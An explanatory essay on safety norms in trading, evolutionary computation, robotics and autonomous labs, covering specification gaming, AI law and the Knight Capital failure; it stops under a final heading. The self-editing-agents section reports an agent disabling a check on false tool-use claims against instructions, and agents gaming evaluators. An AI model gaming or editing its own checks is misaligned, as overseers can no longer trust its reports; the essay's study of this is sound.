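# AI safety norms in trading, robotics, laboratories and other fields that build learning systems

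## Learning systems outside the AI industry, and the safety norms in question

Engineers in several fields build systems that choose their own actions and improve as results come in. Evolutionary computation, which breeds designs by repeated selection, goes back to the 1960s. Trading firms run programs that set prices and send orders faster than any human trader could. Roboticists increasingly train a robot's controller instead of writing it by hand. Chemists have built self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and machines carry out most or all of them. Protein designers use models to propose molecules that a laboratory then makes and tests. These communities have their own conferences, professional bodies and rules, and they developed largely apart from the companies that make chatbots and from those companies' arguments about safety.

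These fields all build learning systems, meaning systems that change their choices in response to results, by any method, whether or not their builders call them AI. Such a system has an objective function, the number that its builders want as large or as small as possible. For a trading program this might be the cost of filling an order, and for a walking robot the distance covered without a fall. The system also has a search method, a rule for picking what to try next based on the results so far. It often runs in a closed loop, a cycle in which it acts, measures the result and picks its next action without a person deciding in between. The fields differ most in how fast this loop runs and whether it is closed. A trading engine may complete it thousands of times a second, while a protein designer who reads a model's proposals and orders three of them keeps the loop open by choosing what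 to test.

### One reaction, three search methods

Suppose a chemist wants to know which temperature gives the most product from a reaction. The objective function is the yield, as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. A computer controls the heater, and an instrument measures the yield after each run. Three runs so far have given 35% at 40 °C, 62% at 60 °C and 48% at 90 °C.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to these results and uses it to pick the next trial. For each temperature T, the model gives a predicted yield μ(T) and an uncertainty σ(T), which is small near temperatures already tried and large in the gaps. The program then ranks temperatures by a formula such as μ(T) + κσ(T), in which the chemist can raise κ to favour less explored temperatures. If κ is 2, a prediction of 64 with an uncertainty of 2 at 65 °C scores 68, and a prediction of 63 with an uncertainty of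 6 at 75 °C scores 75. The next run is therefore at 75 °C, although its predicted yield is slightly lower. Each new result updates the model, so every choice draws on all the earlier experiments, which makes the method useful when experiments are expensive.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps the best-scoring candidates, varies them and recombines them over many generations. It might start with ten temperatures, run the reaction at each, drop the worst five and add five new ones, each the average of two survivors plus a small random change. Parents at 60 °C and 75 °C would give 67.5 °C, which the random change might turn into 69 °C. The algorithm needs only scores, not a model of the reaction, so it works even where nobody can write down how the score depends on the design. Twenty generations on this plan take about a hundred runs, far more than Bayesian optimisation would usually need.

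Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. With a single temperature to choose per run it has little to offer. It becomes useful when the computer can adjust the heater during the run. Each minute the program reads the state of the reaction, s, and takes an action, a: heat, hold or cool. The yield arrives at the end as the reward, r. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow each action in each state, and after every step it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just observed:

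Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. At the last step there is no next state, so the bracket contains only r − Q(s, a). Over many runs, credit for a good yield spreads back to the early actions that made it possible, such as cooling before by-products form. This can take thousands of runs, so engineers often train in simulation, and the simulation's accuracy then limits how good the result can be.

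None of the three methods accounts for anything the number leaves out. If the vessel becomes dangerous above 95 °C and high temperatures score well, the search will try temperatures above 95 °C unless the chemist has set a limit. If the instrument counts a by-product as product, the search will favor conditions that produce the by-product, an example of what researchers call specification gaming.

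### Five norms and their legal standing

Companies that build the largest general-purpose models have adopted a recognisable set of safety practices, and some governments have made part of it law. The main statute in the United States is California's Senate Bill 53 of September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

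California law now requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does if so. The statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but the developer sets its own thresholds for deciding whether a model could cause one.

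Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this last feature in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that companies hold most of the technical expertise and that premature rules could entrench bad policy. They propose that the state let companies design their own practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and check it. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, objects that no law sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. California's government moved towards that view in November 2026, when it published recommendations for the state to set baseline standards in place of the companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law.

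Evaluation before release is partly law. By the time it releases a new model, a large developer in California must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. Outside testing remains voluntary. A newer California law creates state-approved auditors, but as Moses notes, no developer has to hire one. The federal scheme is voluntary too. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed in June, agencies measure models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause ruling out any mandatory licence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides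 which models meet it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had not released the testing framework it completed in August, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the scheme works.

Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users before everyone else, is voluntary. Under the federal scheme, participating developers let the government examine a model for up to 30 days, then open it to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure before releasing it widely. The Federation of American Scientists points out that no public criteria determine who qualifies as a partner.

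Human oversight means that an informed person can approve, watch, stop or reverse what a system does. In the United States, whether someone can stop a frontier model still depends mostly on company policy. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The November recommendations would require shutdown procedures and let the state order their use in an emergency. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes the plan as several layers of intervention rather than a single switch. The European Union's AI Act applies to any system that meets its legal definition of AI, and it requires human oversight for those it classes as high-risk. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, an amendment this summer postponed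 those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products.

Incident reporting is a duty or custom of telling a regulator or one's peers about failures. California law requires it, giving developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The November proposals would shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours for most incidents. They followed a breach in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Newsweek reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the breach.

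### Near misses, safety culture and four questions

California's definition of a critical incident depends heavily on harm. A loss of control or a theft of the model's parameters counts if it causes death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Many near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, therefore fall outside the duty to report. This gap matters because a near miss can reveal the same fault as an accident without the harm, and near misses are usually more common.

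Law can only partly address this. A regulator can demand a report of a death, but it will seldom find out about a valve that stuck for a minute and then opened. Whether a technician mentions the valve depends on safety culture, a field's shared habits around looking for hazards, reporting them and acting on them. Strict statutes don't guarantee good habits, and a field with hardly any statutes may still have a strong custom of admitting mistakes.

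Fields this different are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions about each. The chemist's temperature controller can serve as a trial case.

The question of what a system decides unaided comes before any question about its technique. The controller picks one number within a range, and a person chose the range, the chemicals and the goal. The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body for wholesale markets, argues in *AI in Trading* (2026) that risk arises from the scope and complexity of the task, not from the AI method. On that view, a simple formula with authority to send a million orders deserves more worry than a deep neural network that suggests where to send one. Laboratory researchers similarly grade their systems by degree of autonomy. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent's freedom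 should depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of the action it would take.

A chemist can stop a learning system that runs a reactor by cutting the power, if she is in the room and notices the problem in time. In fast markets nobody notices in time, so firms place automatic limits on price, order size and total exposure between the model and the exchange. FMSB stresses that these limits sit outside the AI component. The same applies to the reactor, because a thermal fuse still works if the software has failed, while a safety routine inside that software may not.

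Before using a system, people might test the software alone, the whole apparatus with a harmless solvent, or nothing. A system that keeps learning from live results is harder to test, because it soon differs from the version that passed. Staged release is also a form of testing, since the early users are in effect a further trial.

If a laboratory's reactor overheats, the laboratory may be the only one to know, or the news may reach a regulator, other laboratories or the public. California's law for AI developers limits who learns of failures. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary with the names removed. A rival developer with the same flaw in its own model could easily never hear of the failure.

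AI developers are not necessarily ahead of other fields on these safety norms. European rules already require human supervision of trading algorithms, while California's emergency shutdown power is still a recommendation.

### The shifting label

"Building AI without calling it AI" is a fair description of these fields' origins, professional bodies and rules, but it fits their present tools much less well.

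People in trading disagree about what counts as AI. FMSB now publishes under the title "AI in trading", but it declined to draw a line between AI and other statistics, and it notes that some people do not count machine learning as AI at all. It found that firms mostly use AI in small modules of larger systems, such as those that forecast prices or volumes. But in one of its illustrative cases, a currency dealer uses language models to turn news into trading signals and reinforcement learning to adjust the prices it shows to clients, with automatic limits checking each trade before it goes out. FMSB sees no clear need at present for separate AI regulation in this area. Its evidence comes from discussions with its own members, who would bear the cost of new rules, so it is a better guide to how practitioners use and talk about AI than to whether their existing controls are enough.

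In laboratories the change has gone further. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe agents built on language models, as chatbots are, that plan a series of experiments and use the methods in the chemist's example, Bayesian optimisation or reinforcement learning, as tools. The researchers add that most deployed agents rely on a small set of proprietary models. Their first roadmap for the field, a year earlier, mentioned intellectual property and liability only briefly. The 2026 version makes safety, security and governance one of its seven main headings, and in it the researchers report that screening at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment is still largely voluntary.

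Some of the AI industry's rules still apply when a laboratory uses a commercial model. California's transparency duties can apply to the language model running an experiment if its training used enough computing power, but not to the optimiser, robot arm or reactor it controls. Those stay under whatever rules the laboratory already had.

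## Evolutionary algorithms that exploit their objectives

An evolutionary algorithm can select only for what its objective function measures. When that function leaves out something the designers want, the result is often specification gaming, in which a candidate scores well in a way they did not intend. Researchers in evolutionary computation have run into this for decades and mostly treated it as a nuisance or a good story. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of these stories from the work of more than 50 researchers.

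### Four cases

In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. Each had a body made of blocks and a small neural network driving its joints, and the objective function was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures evolved tall, stiff bodies that fell over. A tall body starts with potential energy and converts it into speed as it falls, and some of the creatures added a somersault to keep moving. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

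The second case comes from automatic program repair, in which an evolutionary algorithm edits a faulty program until it works. The objective function rewarded candidates whose output was close to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted those files when it ran. The scoring code gave full marks when a file was missing, so every other candidate got a perfect score as well.

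In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier. The objective function favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. They applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded zero stress and gave a perfect score to a controller that would have been disastrous on a real carrier.

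Charles Ofria's case bears most directly on testing before use. He wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his system measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds still rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received those inputs and copied quickly otherwise. Ofria then randomised the inputs, which only partly helped. Programs evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking speeds along each line of descent in the live population. None of this required anything like intent in the programs, because the test deleted the fast mutants it could identify and left the others to reproduce.

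### Why stronger selection makes it worse

An invented example, loosely based on Sims's creatures, shows the general mechanism. Suppose 99 in every 100 random designs are walkers. They cover between 0 and 10 metres, with every distance equally likely, and the objective function scores them correctly. The other 1 in 100 is a tower that falls over. It cannot walk, so its true value is 0, but the objective function scores it 12. The experimenter draws n designs at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

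All n designs are walkers with probability 0.99ⁿ, and the best of n walkers covers 10n/(n + 1) metres on average. If the draw includes even one tower, a tower wins. So:

expected true distance = 0.99ⁿ × 10n/(n + 1)

expected score = expected true distance + 12 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Designs compared (n) | Expected score | Expected true distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
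| 1,000 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

Selecting on the score works well up to a point. With a hundred designs the highest score is still rising, but the winner is on average worse than a design picked at random, and with a thousand it is almost certainly a tower. An experimenter who tested this objective function on batches of ten would see a tower win about one time in ten, and might reasonably conclude that the function was fine. A real evolutionary algorithm would probably go wrong sooner than random sampling does, because the first tower to appear becomes a parent. Lehman and colleagues add that a loophole is often easier to reach than the behaviour the experimenter intended.

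Evolutionary algorithms can exploit a repaired objective function too. When Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, he first scored them by the height of their centre of gravity, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then switched to measuring how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. The search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell over head first and swung its foot into the air.

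### A collection without a count

For the 2018 paper, the organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The individual stories are fairly trustworthy because they come from the people who ran the experiments. But the collection can't be used to estimate how often specification gaming happens, because contributors sent in what they remembered and found striking, the organisers picked the best, and nobody recorded how many runs had gone normally. The 32 cases also aren't all failures, since two of the paper's four categories cover legitimate solutions that were better than expected and results that resemble biology. Lehman and colleagues believe from experience, without having measured it, that the field's most common surprise is probably a gap between what experimenters meant to select and what they did select.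 They suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised at all, though it would still rely on self-reports.

They attribute the missing record mostly to how scientists publish. A paper normally reports the final successful set-up as if it were the only one, and reviewers often punish those who do otherwise. The surprises were also beside the point of the research, so people fixed the bug, moved on and told the story at a conference. In safety terms these were near misses. Researchers seem to have admitted them freely, which is an important part of a safety culture, but only by word of mouth, so a newcomer who had not heard the stories would have to repeat the mistakes.

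### Two attempts to make safety a research topic

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, argued that the field had avoided safety problems by keeping its experiments simple, and that it would meet them as soon as evolved systems left the laboratory. He took five problems from a list that Dario Amodei and colleagues had drawn up for machine learning, and applied each to an office-cleaning robot with an evolved controller:

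- Negative side effects: the robot reaches its destination but breaks a vase on the way, because nothing in the objective function protects vases.
- Reward hacking, another name for specification gaming: the robot earns credit for each mess it cleans, so it makes new messes.
- Scalable oversight: thorough inspection is expensive, and a robot that people judge at a glance may hide dirt under the rug.
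- Safe exploration: a robot may have to break a vase before it learns not to, and a random mutation of a safe controller may be unsafe.
- Distributional shift: the robot meets conditions that were absent from its training. Lehman notes that some evolutionary robotics experiments never test for this, because they train and test in the same environment.

A typical simulated world contains a wheeled robot, some walls and perhaps a light switch, so there is nothing valuable to break. Lehman therefore asked for new benchmarks, such as mazes with holes that would destroy the robot, or test environments held back from training. He also wanted more work on letting people guide selection, and on models that predict human judgements from measurements that are easier to collect. He thought evolutionary search could in turn help AI safety by generating varied test cases that expose rare failures in other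 systems.

A year later, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) took up the harder case of open-ended search, which has no fixed target and instead sets up conditions under which new things keep appearing, as in biological evolution. The paper distinguishes the experimenter's ideal objective, the algorithm's explicit incentives, and the incentives of any learning agents the search produces. If the ideal objective of biological evolution were to create beneficial intelligence, its explicit incentive would be survival and reproduction, and the incentives of the agents it produced would include desires such as hunger, which can lead to obesity where food is plentiful. In ordinary optimisation the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the goal, but in open-ended search it is closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to the goal,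 so the experimenter has much less control. Tighter control may also remove the creativity that is the reason for using open-ended search.

The research problems that Ecoffet and colleagues name follow from this tension. One is predictability, which researchers could study by running a search for a while, splitting it into copies with different random seeds and measuring how far the copies diverge. Another is automatic interpretability, which is needed because a search that invents new kinds of neural network will produce them faster than people can analyse them by hand. They also propose benchmarks. In one, the search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. Another uses a crude simulator for training and a more accurate one as a stand-in for the real world. They say they have few confident recommendations.

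The clearest follow-up has come from people who work on open-ended AI. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) builds on the conflict between creativity and control, and argues that constraints that suit a system early on may stop working as it changes, so people have to keep revising them. Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the 2018 and 2020 papers, is also a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine, described below, and its safety discussion cites the 2020 paper. The concern now extends to much more capable systems than those the original group first wrote about.

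### Language models as the source of variation

Older evolutionary algorithms changed their candidates at random. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google DeepMind in which language models propose the changes. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The system picks earlier programs from a database, shows them to a language model with their scores, asks for an edit, runs the edited program through the evaluator and stores the result. No person decides anything between rounds, so the loop is closed. The user controls the goal, the boundaries and how long the search runs.

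AlphaEvolve was tested on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which was 56 years old. It wrote a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, according to DeepMind figures reported by AIwire (2025). It also sped up the training of the language model it runs on.

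AlphaEvolve's users report specification gaming too. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems and concluded that the choice of evaluator strongly affects the quality of the results. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a related system, cites their experience as a reason to hand-design an evaluator that candidates cannot exploit. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), mathematicians describe early runs in which candidates scored well by using information about elapsed time that had leaked into the data. They also had to check whether apparently perfect scores came from weak tests. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that without careful scoring, the search tends either to stall or to exploit gaps in the evaluator.

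A milder version of the same drift appeared in safety work, when researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that the evolved programs gained less on the final test than their scores during the search had suggested. The search had overfitted to the score it was given, though the programs had not cheated in any notable way.

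Reports differ on how hard it is to write a good evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts worked for many months to uncover hidden constraints and find objectives that led to valid solutions. Both may be right, since writing down a score is quick and finding out what it omits can take much longer. Using another language model as the evaluator does not yet solve the problem. In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025), users of OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve, had a model grade the same program repeatedly and got scores across the entire possible range. They recommend using language models to filter out programs that cheat and conventional code to do the scoring.

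*AgenticEvolve* (October 2026) is one of the few sources that report how many runs were checked for exploitation. Its researchers audited 90 reported runs and 13 earlier attempts for signs that the language models had exploited the evaluator. The models never read the hidden test data, although error messages had often revealed where the evaluator was stored. In two runs, they deliberately used failed evaluations as extra feedback, which the researchers had not intended. Two cases in about a hundred runs from one project are weak evidence about other systems. If audits like this became routine, the field could measure how often exploitation occurs, which the 2018 collection could not show.

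### Agents that edit their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system of the same name that improves itself, whereas AlphaEvolve improves programs that a user gives it. The system begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The modified agent then takes a coding test, and it joins the archive if it can still edit code. The language model stays fixed throughout.

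Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements carried over to language models that the search had not used, which suggests that most of the gain was genuine.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the system to reduce how often the language model falsely claimed to have used a software tool, with an automatic check supplying the score. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it had changed its own code so that the check no longer detected false claims, despite an instruction to leave the relevant part alone. The researchers had already hidden the checking code from the agents, because they gamed the check more often when they could see it.

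The researchers' precautions were more thorough than anything in the 2018 anecdotes. They ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to its host computer, with strict time limits and restricted network access. They also monitored the changes, kept a complete record of every agent's ancestry and did not use the evolved agents in real software work. The sandbox could contain damage but could not correct a misleading score, so the researchers relied on inspecting what the agents had changed to catch such scores. The paper lists human oversight among its precautions, but it also explains that the system evaluates each self-modification without human intervention. People monitored and reviewed the changes but did not have to approve them before they took effect.

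The agents also could not alter the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues attribute this limit to their computing budget, so it had little to do with safety and need not hold once more computing power is available. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), one successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure of whole family lines of agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that another, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for self-modification itself editable.

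Some of this work is subject to conference rules. Zhang and colleagues affirm that they followed the code of ethics of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and their statement discusses misuse, dual-use risks and safeguards for releasing the code. ICLR is not an evolutionary-computation venue, so its code of ethics doesn't show what the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference or the artificial-life meetings expect of authors. Legal coverage is also uneven, since some optimisation methods fall outside the EU's AI Act.

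### Is anyone at risk from a simulation?

Most evolutionary search runs inside a computer and harms nobody until someone uses the result. Sims's creatures existed only in simulation, and Feldt's controller was never used on an aircraft. Lehman accepts that gaming in simulation wastes little more than the experimenter's time. It can also be useful, because a search that exploits a bug in a simulator reveals the bug. On this view, strict rules for the search itself would burden thousands of harmless experiments, and it makes more sense to check results when they are put to use in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues likewise expected many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from the move out of simulation.

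This is a good argument for leaving ordinary research alone, but it is weaker for systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose candidates run commands on a real computer during the search. The candidate that deleted its target files had already shown how a search can affect the machine it runs on. Search results are also put to use much sooner than before. Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that an evolved circuit design has gone into the company's next generation of AI chips and that evolved rules have made one of its main databases more efficient. Google Cloud offers the system to outside customers, and anyone can use an open-source alternative such as the one in *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

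A check at the point of use gives more protection when it can confirm that a result is correct. Anyone can confirm that a method for multiplying matrices gives the right answer, and engineers can verify that a simplified circuit still computes the same function. A rule for scheduling work across data centres is harder to verify, because it may perform well under every load in the evaluator and fail under one that was left out.

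## The Knight Capital failure and the rules for algorithmic trading

Faulty trading software can lose money as soon as it connects to an exchange. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a botched software installation. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure in its settlement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

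### The morning of 1 August 2012

Knight's order router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders from elsewhere in the firm into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop once it had started.

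In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code to take part. The code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight's staff installed the code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. No written procedure required a colleague to check the work.

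At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without stopping. From 212 parent orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors traded at prices that Knight's error had distorted.

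Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits, and lagged when volumes were high. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could block orders. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the problem while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

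Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It was the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its Market Access Rule. By then Knight's parent company had merged with a rival, GETCO.

### Why a failure without learning still matters

SMARS followed fixed instructions rather than learning from results, and on the affected servers it no longer responded even to the number of shares already traded. The case still matters for learning systems because little of what went wrong depended on how the software made its decisions. A trained model would have been just as exposed to a missed server, a disconnected limit and the lack of a shutdown plan.

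The fault would also have been harder to recognise in a learning system. A router should never buy more shares than the customer ordered, so automatically comparing outgoing with incoming orders would have caught Power Peg almost at once. A model that chooses its own quantities cannot be checked as simply. Its behaviour can also change after retraining, even if nobody changes its code.

### The US Market Access Rule

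Knight was already subject to a rule written for this kind of event. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange, whether it trades for itself or for customers.

The rule requires a broker to have controls that check orders before they leave the firm. The controls must block any order that would take the customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a hedge fund that trades through a broker cannot set its own limits. However, a broker may delegate some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker. At least once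 a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The annual certification did little good at Knight. Its staff concluded in 2011 that its controls satisfied the rule, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate without noticing that it said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that it complied.

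Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too. The SEC criticised this habit of preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred.

### The European rules, from testing to annual review

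Europe's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, has applied since January 2018, and the United Kingdom kept it after leaving the EU.

RTS 6 requires a firm to test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before deploying it or substantially updating it. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. Someone chosen by senior management then authorises the deployment. The firm must also set advance limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the number and value of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of exchanges it uses. These rules amount to a compulsory form of staged release, which AI developers practise voluntarily. They might not have prevented Knight's failure, because its mistake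 came during installation, after the point at which RTS 6 requires a review.

While the algorithm is running, the trader responsible for it and an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds. During the failure, SMARS made about 7,400 trades every five seconds, so human monitoring can only supplement automatic limits.

Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange. It cannot reverse completed trades, and at Knight it would have achieved little unless someone also stopped SMARS from sending new orders. For that reason, a separate provision requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

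Once a year the firm assesses whether it complies with the regulation. Its risk managers write a report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check it, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes stress tests at twice the firm's highest message and trade volumes from the previous six months.

### One order through the checks

RTS 6 lists the automatic checks that an order must pass before it reaches an exchange, but lets each firm choose the numbers. Suppose a firm's algorithm is buying 10,000 shares that trade at about €50, in child orders of 500. It has sent 18 of them, or 9,000 shares, and now wants to send the nineteenth at €50.10. With invented limits, the checks might look like this:

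| Check | Limit | With this order |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €48.50 to €51.50 | €50.10 |
| Size of the order | 1,000 shares | 500 shares |
| Value of the order | €50,000 | €25,050 |
| Messages in the past second | 50 | 3 |
| Total sent for the parent order | 10,000 shares | 9,500 shares |
| Repeats before automatic shut-off | 25 | 19 |
| The firm's total exposure | €20,000,000 | €19,625,050 |

The order passes every check and goes to the exchange. If a typing error had made the price €501, the first check would have blocked it.

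Suppose the algorithm has Power Peg's fault and keeps sending the same order a few times a second. The first four checks block none of these orders, because each is normal by itself. The fifth blocks order 21, which would take the total to 10,500 shares. Without the fifth check, the sixth would switch the algorithm off after order 25, until a designated person switched it back on. Without either, the exposure limit would block order 34. Knight's router had no working equivalent of these last three checks. It had a price limit, but the limit did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

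The fifth check comes from ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, and is not in the text of RTS 6. ESMA says that limits on individual child orders are not enough, and that firms should check the running total in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. Firms must have hard blocks, which a trader cannot override alone. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold.

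### Why the method does not matter

Whether these duties apply depends on what the software does. Under the EU's main law on financial markets, trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. ESMA stresses that the rules still apply if a person approves each order before it goes out. They cover a router that splits up orders, as SMARS did, but not one that only passes them to an exchange. They also do not cover software that only suggests a trade to a person, who then places the order by hand. The US rule is broader because it applies to a broker's access to the market, and so includes orders that people type in themselves.

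A ten-line formula and a neural network that send the same orders therefore face the same basic checks. California's law for AI developers, by contrast, applies only above a threshold of computing power used in training. The trading approach has the advantage that nobody needs to decide what counts as AI. The trading rules also matter in practice because, as ESMA notes, the EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk.

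RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, so ESMA's guidance explains how the existing duties apply to it. ESMA treats retraining a machine-learning component as a change after which firms should consider testing again. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This approach is sensible for a model that a firm retrains every month, but if a model adjusts itself after every trade, the guidance leaves the firm to decide when the accumulated changes have become material.

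### What supervisors have found at firms

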